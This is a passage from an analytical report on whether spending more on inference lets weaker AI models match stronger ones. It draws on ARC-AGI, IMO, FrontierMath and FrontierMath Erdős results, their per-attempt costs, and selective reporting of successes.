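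The gap can be far wider on a newer test. These scores come from ARC Prize's table:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Inkling 2 Small makes almost no progress on ARC-AGI-3, even though its ARC-AGI-2 results might suggest that a moderate amount of extra inference would bring it level with Gemini 4 Argon. Differences in scaffolds, which had a huge effect on Astra's score, could explain part of this gap. Still, an exchange rate between inference and model capability may be a poor guide to how weaker models will do on a new kind of task if it comes from a test they have nearly mastered.

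### Contest mathematics and FrontierMath

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the system searched for up to three days on a single problem. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

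Training clearly replaced a lot of specialised search that year. But the 2025 systems were experimental versions with undisclosed inference budgets, so they don't show when an ordinary model reached silver-medal level.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's main set of mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI sells as the version of GPT-5.2 that puts more effort into each question, solved 15 of the 48 problems (31%), including four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort solved 17%. The Decoder reports that Epoch had to run Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website, so the conditions weren't identical.

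Repeated attempts also help. GPT-5 Pro had earlier solved six problems in one run and eight over two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75% on Epoch's standard scaffold, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports. Epoch had corrected the test since the earlier score of 31%. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, says Epoch fixed 135 problems across all of FrontierMath and removed 12, and that the errors had probably caused right answers to be marked wrong. Part of the rise therefore comes from the corrections, and the true lag could be longer than five months.

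People sometimes credit heavy inference with solving a problem that a model could have solved without it. Two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to produce the first AI solution to one of Epoch's unsolved research problems. When Epoch gave the same problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all three could solve it at least some of the time, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

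Something similar happened in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a commentator who pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. The weaker models may have been able to prove it earlier if someone had asked them to. But they also had an easier job, because people now knew that AI could solve the problem.

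### Unsolved problems on a fixed budget

The best evidence on whether spending more can make up for a weaker model comes from a test of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing them, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so there is almost no doubt about whether it has succeeded.

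Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch also made many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different scaffolds. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's paper on the test, lists how often each attempt worked.

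| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None succeeded |

Extra inference therefore found more solutions. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. But the returns fell quickly. The original run cost about $20,000 for two solutions, or $10,000 each, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five. The three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each, counting the failed attempts.

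The 172 failures suggest that the next solution would be expensive too. If the 56 problems were all equally hard, we could be 95% confident that Astra's chance on each attempt was below 1.7%. At $600 an attempt, a solution would then cost at least $35,000 on average. But a few of the problems are probably much easier than the others, and Astra may have no realistic chance of solving most of the rest.

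Sol is a weaker model than Astra, but its tokens cost about half as much, so the same $300 bought roughly twice as many. Sol still failed on problem 74, which Astra solved every time, once for only $47. Doubling the tokens wasn't enough to make up for the difference between the two models.

However, each weaker model attempted each problem only once. The four models failed all eight of their attempts at the two problems that Astra always solved, which is compatible with an average success rate as high as 31%. If Sol's chance were 10% per attempt, it would need 22 attempts, costing $6,600, for a 90% chance of success, whereas if it were one in a million, no realistic budget would be enough. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, and Adamczewski and Bloom hope that someone will systematically measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget.

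The test may also underestimate every model, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model's 18-page disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find the right idea and run out of money while formalising it. The scaffold probably didn't limit the models' results, since its two main aids, helper agents and a library of older papers, had made no difference to accuracy on a similar set of open conjectures.

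Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems it tracks by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. At least 12 of the 17 are problems that Epoch hadn't solved in its attempts with Astra. Outsiders can't tell whether better training or more inference made the difference without knowing the model and how much inference it used. Still, this may be the year's most informative result on that question.

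### What the record leaves out

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in research mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." This selective reporting makes heavy inference look better than it is, because a laboratory that spends a million dollars on a problem without solving it has no reason to announce the failure. The table of firsts has the same bias, since it starts from well-known successes.

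Developers also rarely disclose how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost, or how much human guidance the AI had. Lean had checked the proofs for Astra's ten problems, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that none had been peer reviewed. Someone still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original questions and that the results were important.

Another bias is that puzzles, contest problems and formal proofs all have answers that are easy to check. Apart from the effect of special training for popular benchmarks, the lags should therefore be close to the most favourable for heavy inference, yet they were strikingly short.

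### Closer to paid work

Skill at mathematics doesn't carry over evenly to other work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra first on its index of mathematical ability, with 170 points, but Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. A software company and a mathematics department therefore couldn't both rely on a single threshold score to choose a system.

According to the same page, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit using it. But few of them can have had six-figure inference budgets, so AI seems to have spread through the profession mainly as models became useful at ordinary prices. Over the same months, heavy inference produced famous individual results, which didn't require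 many people to have access to it.

Solving problems is also only part of research. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. All of the tests above give the model a question, so they can't show whether a budget a thousand times larger would help it choose one.

In late 2026, models still did much better on benchmarks than at jobs. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three ARC-AGI tests in November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra was among the models that fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee that month.
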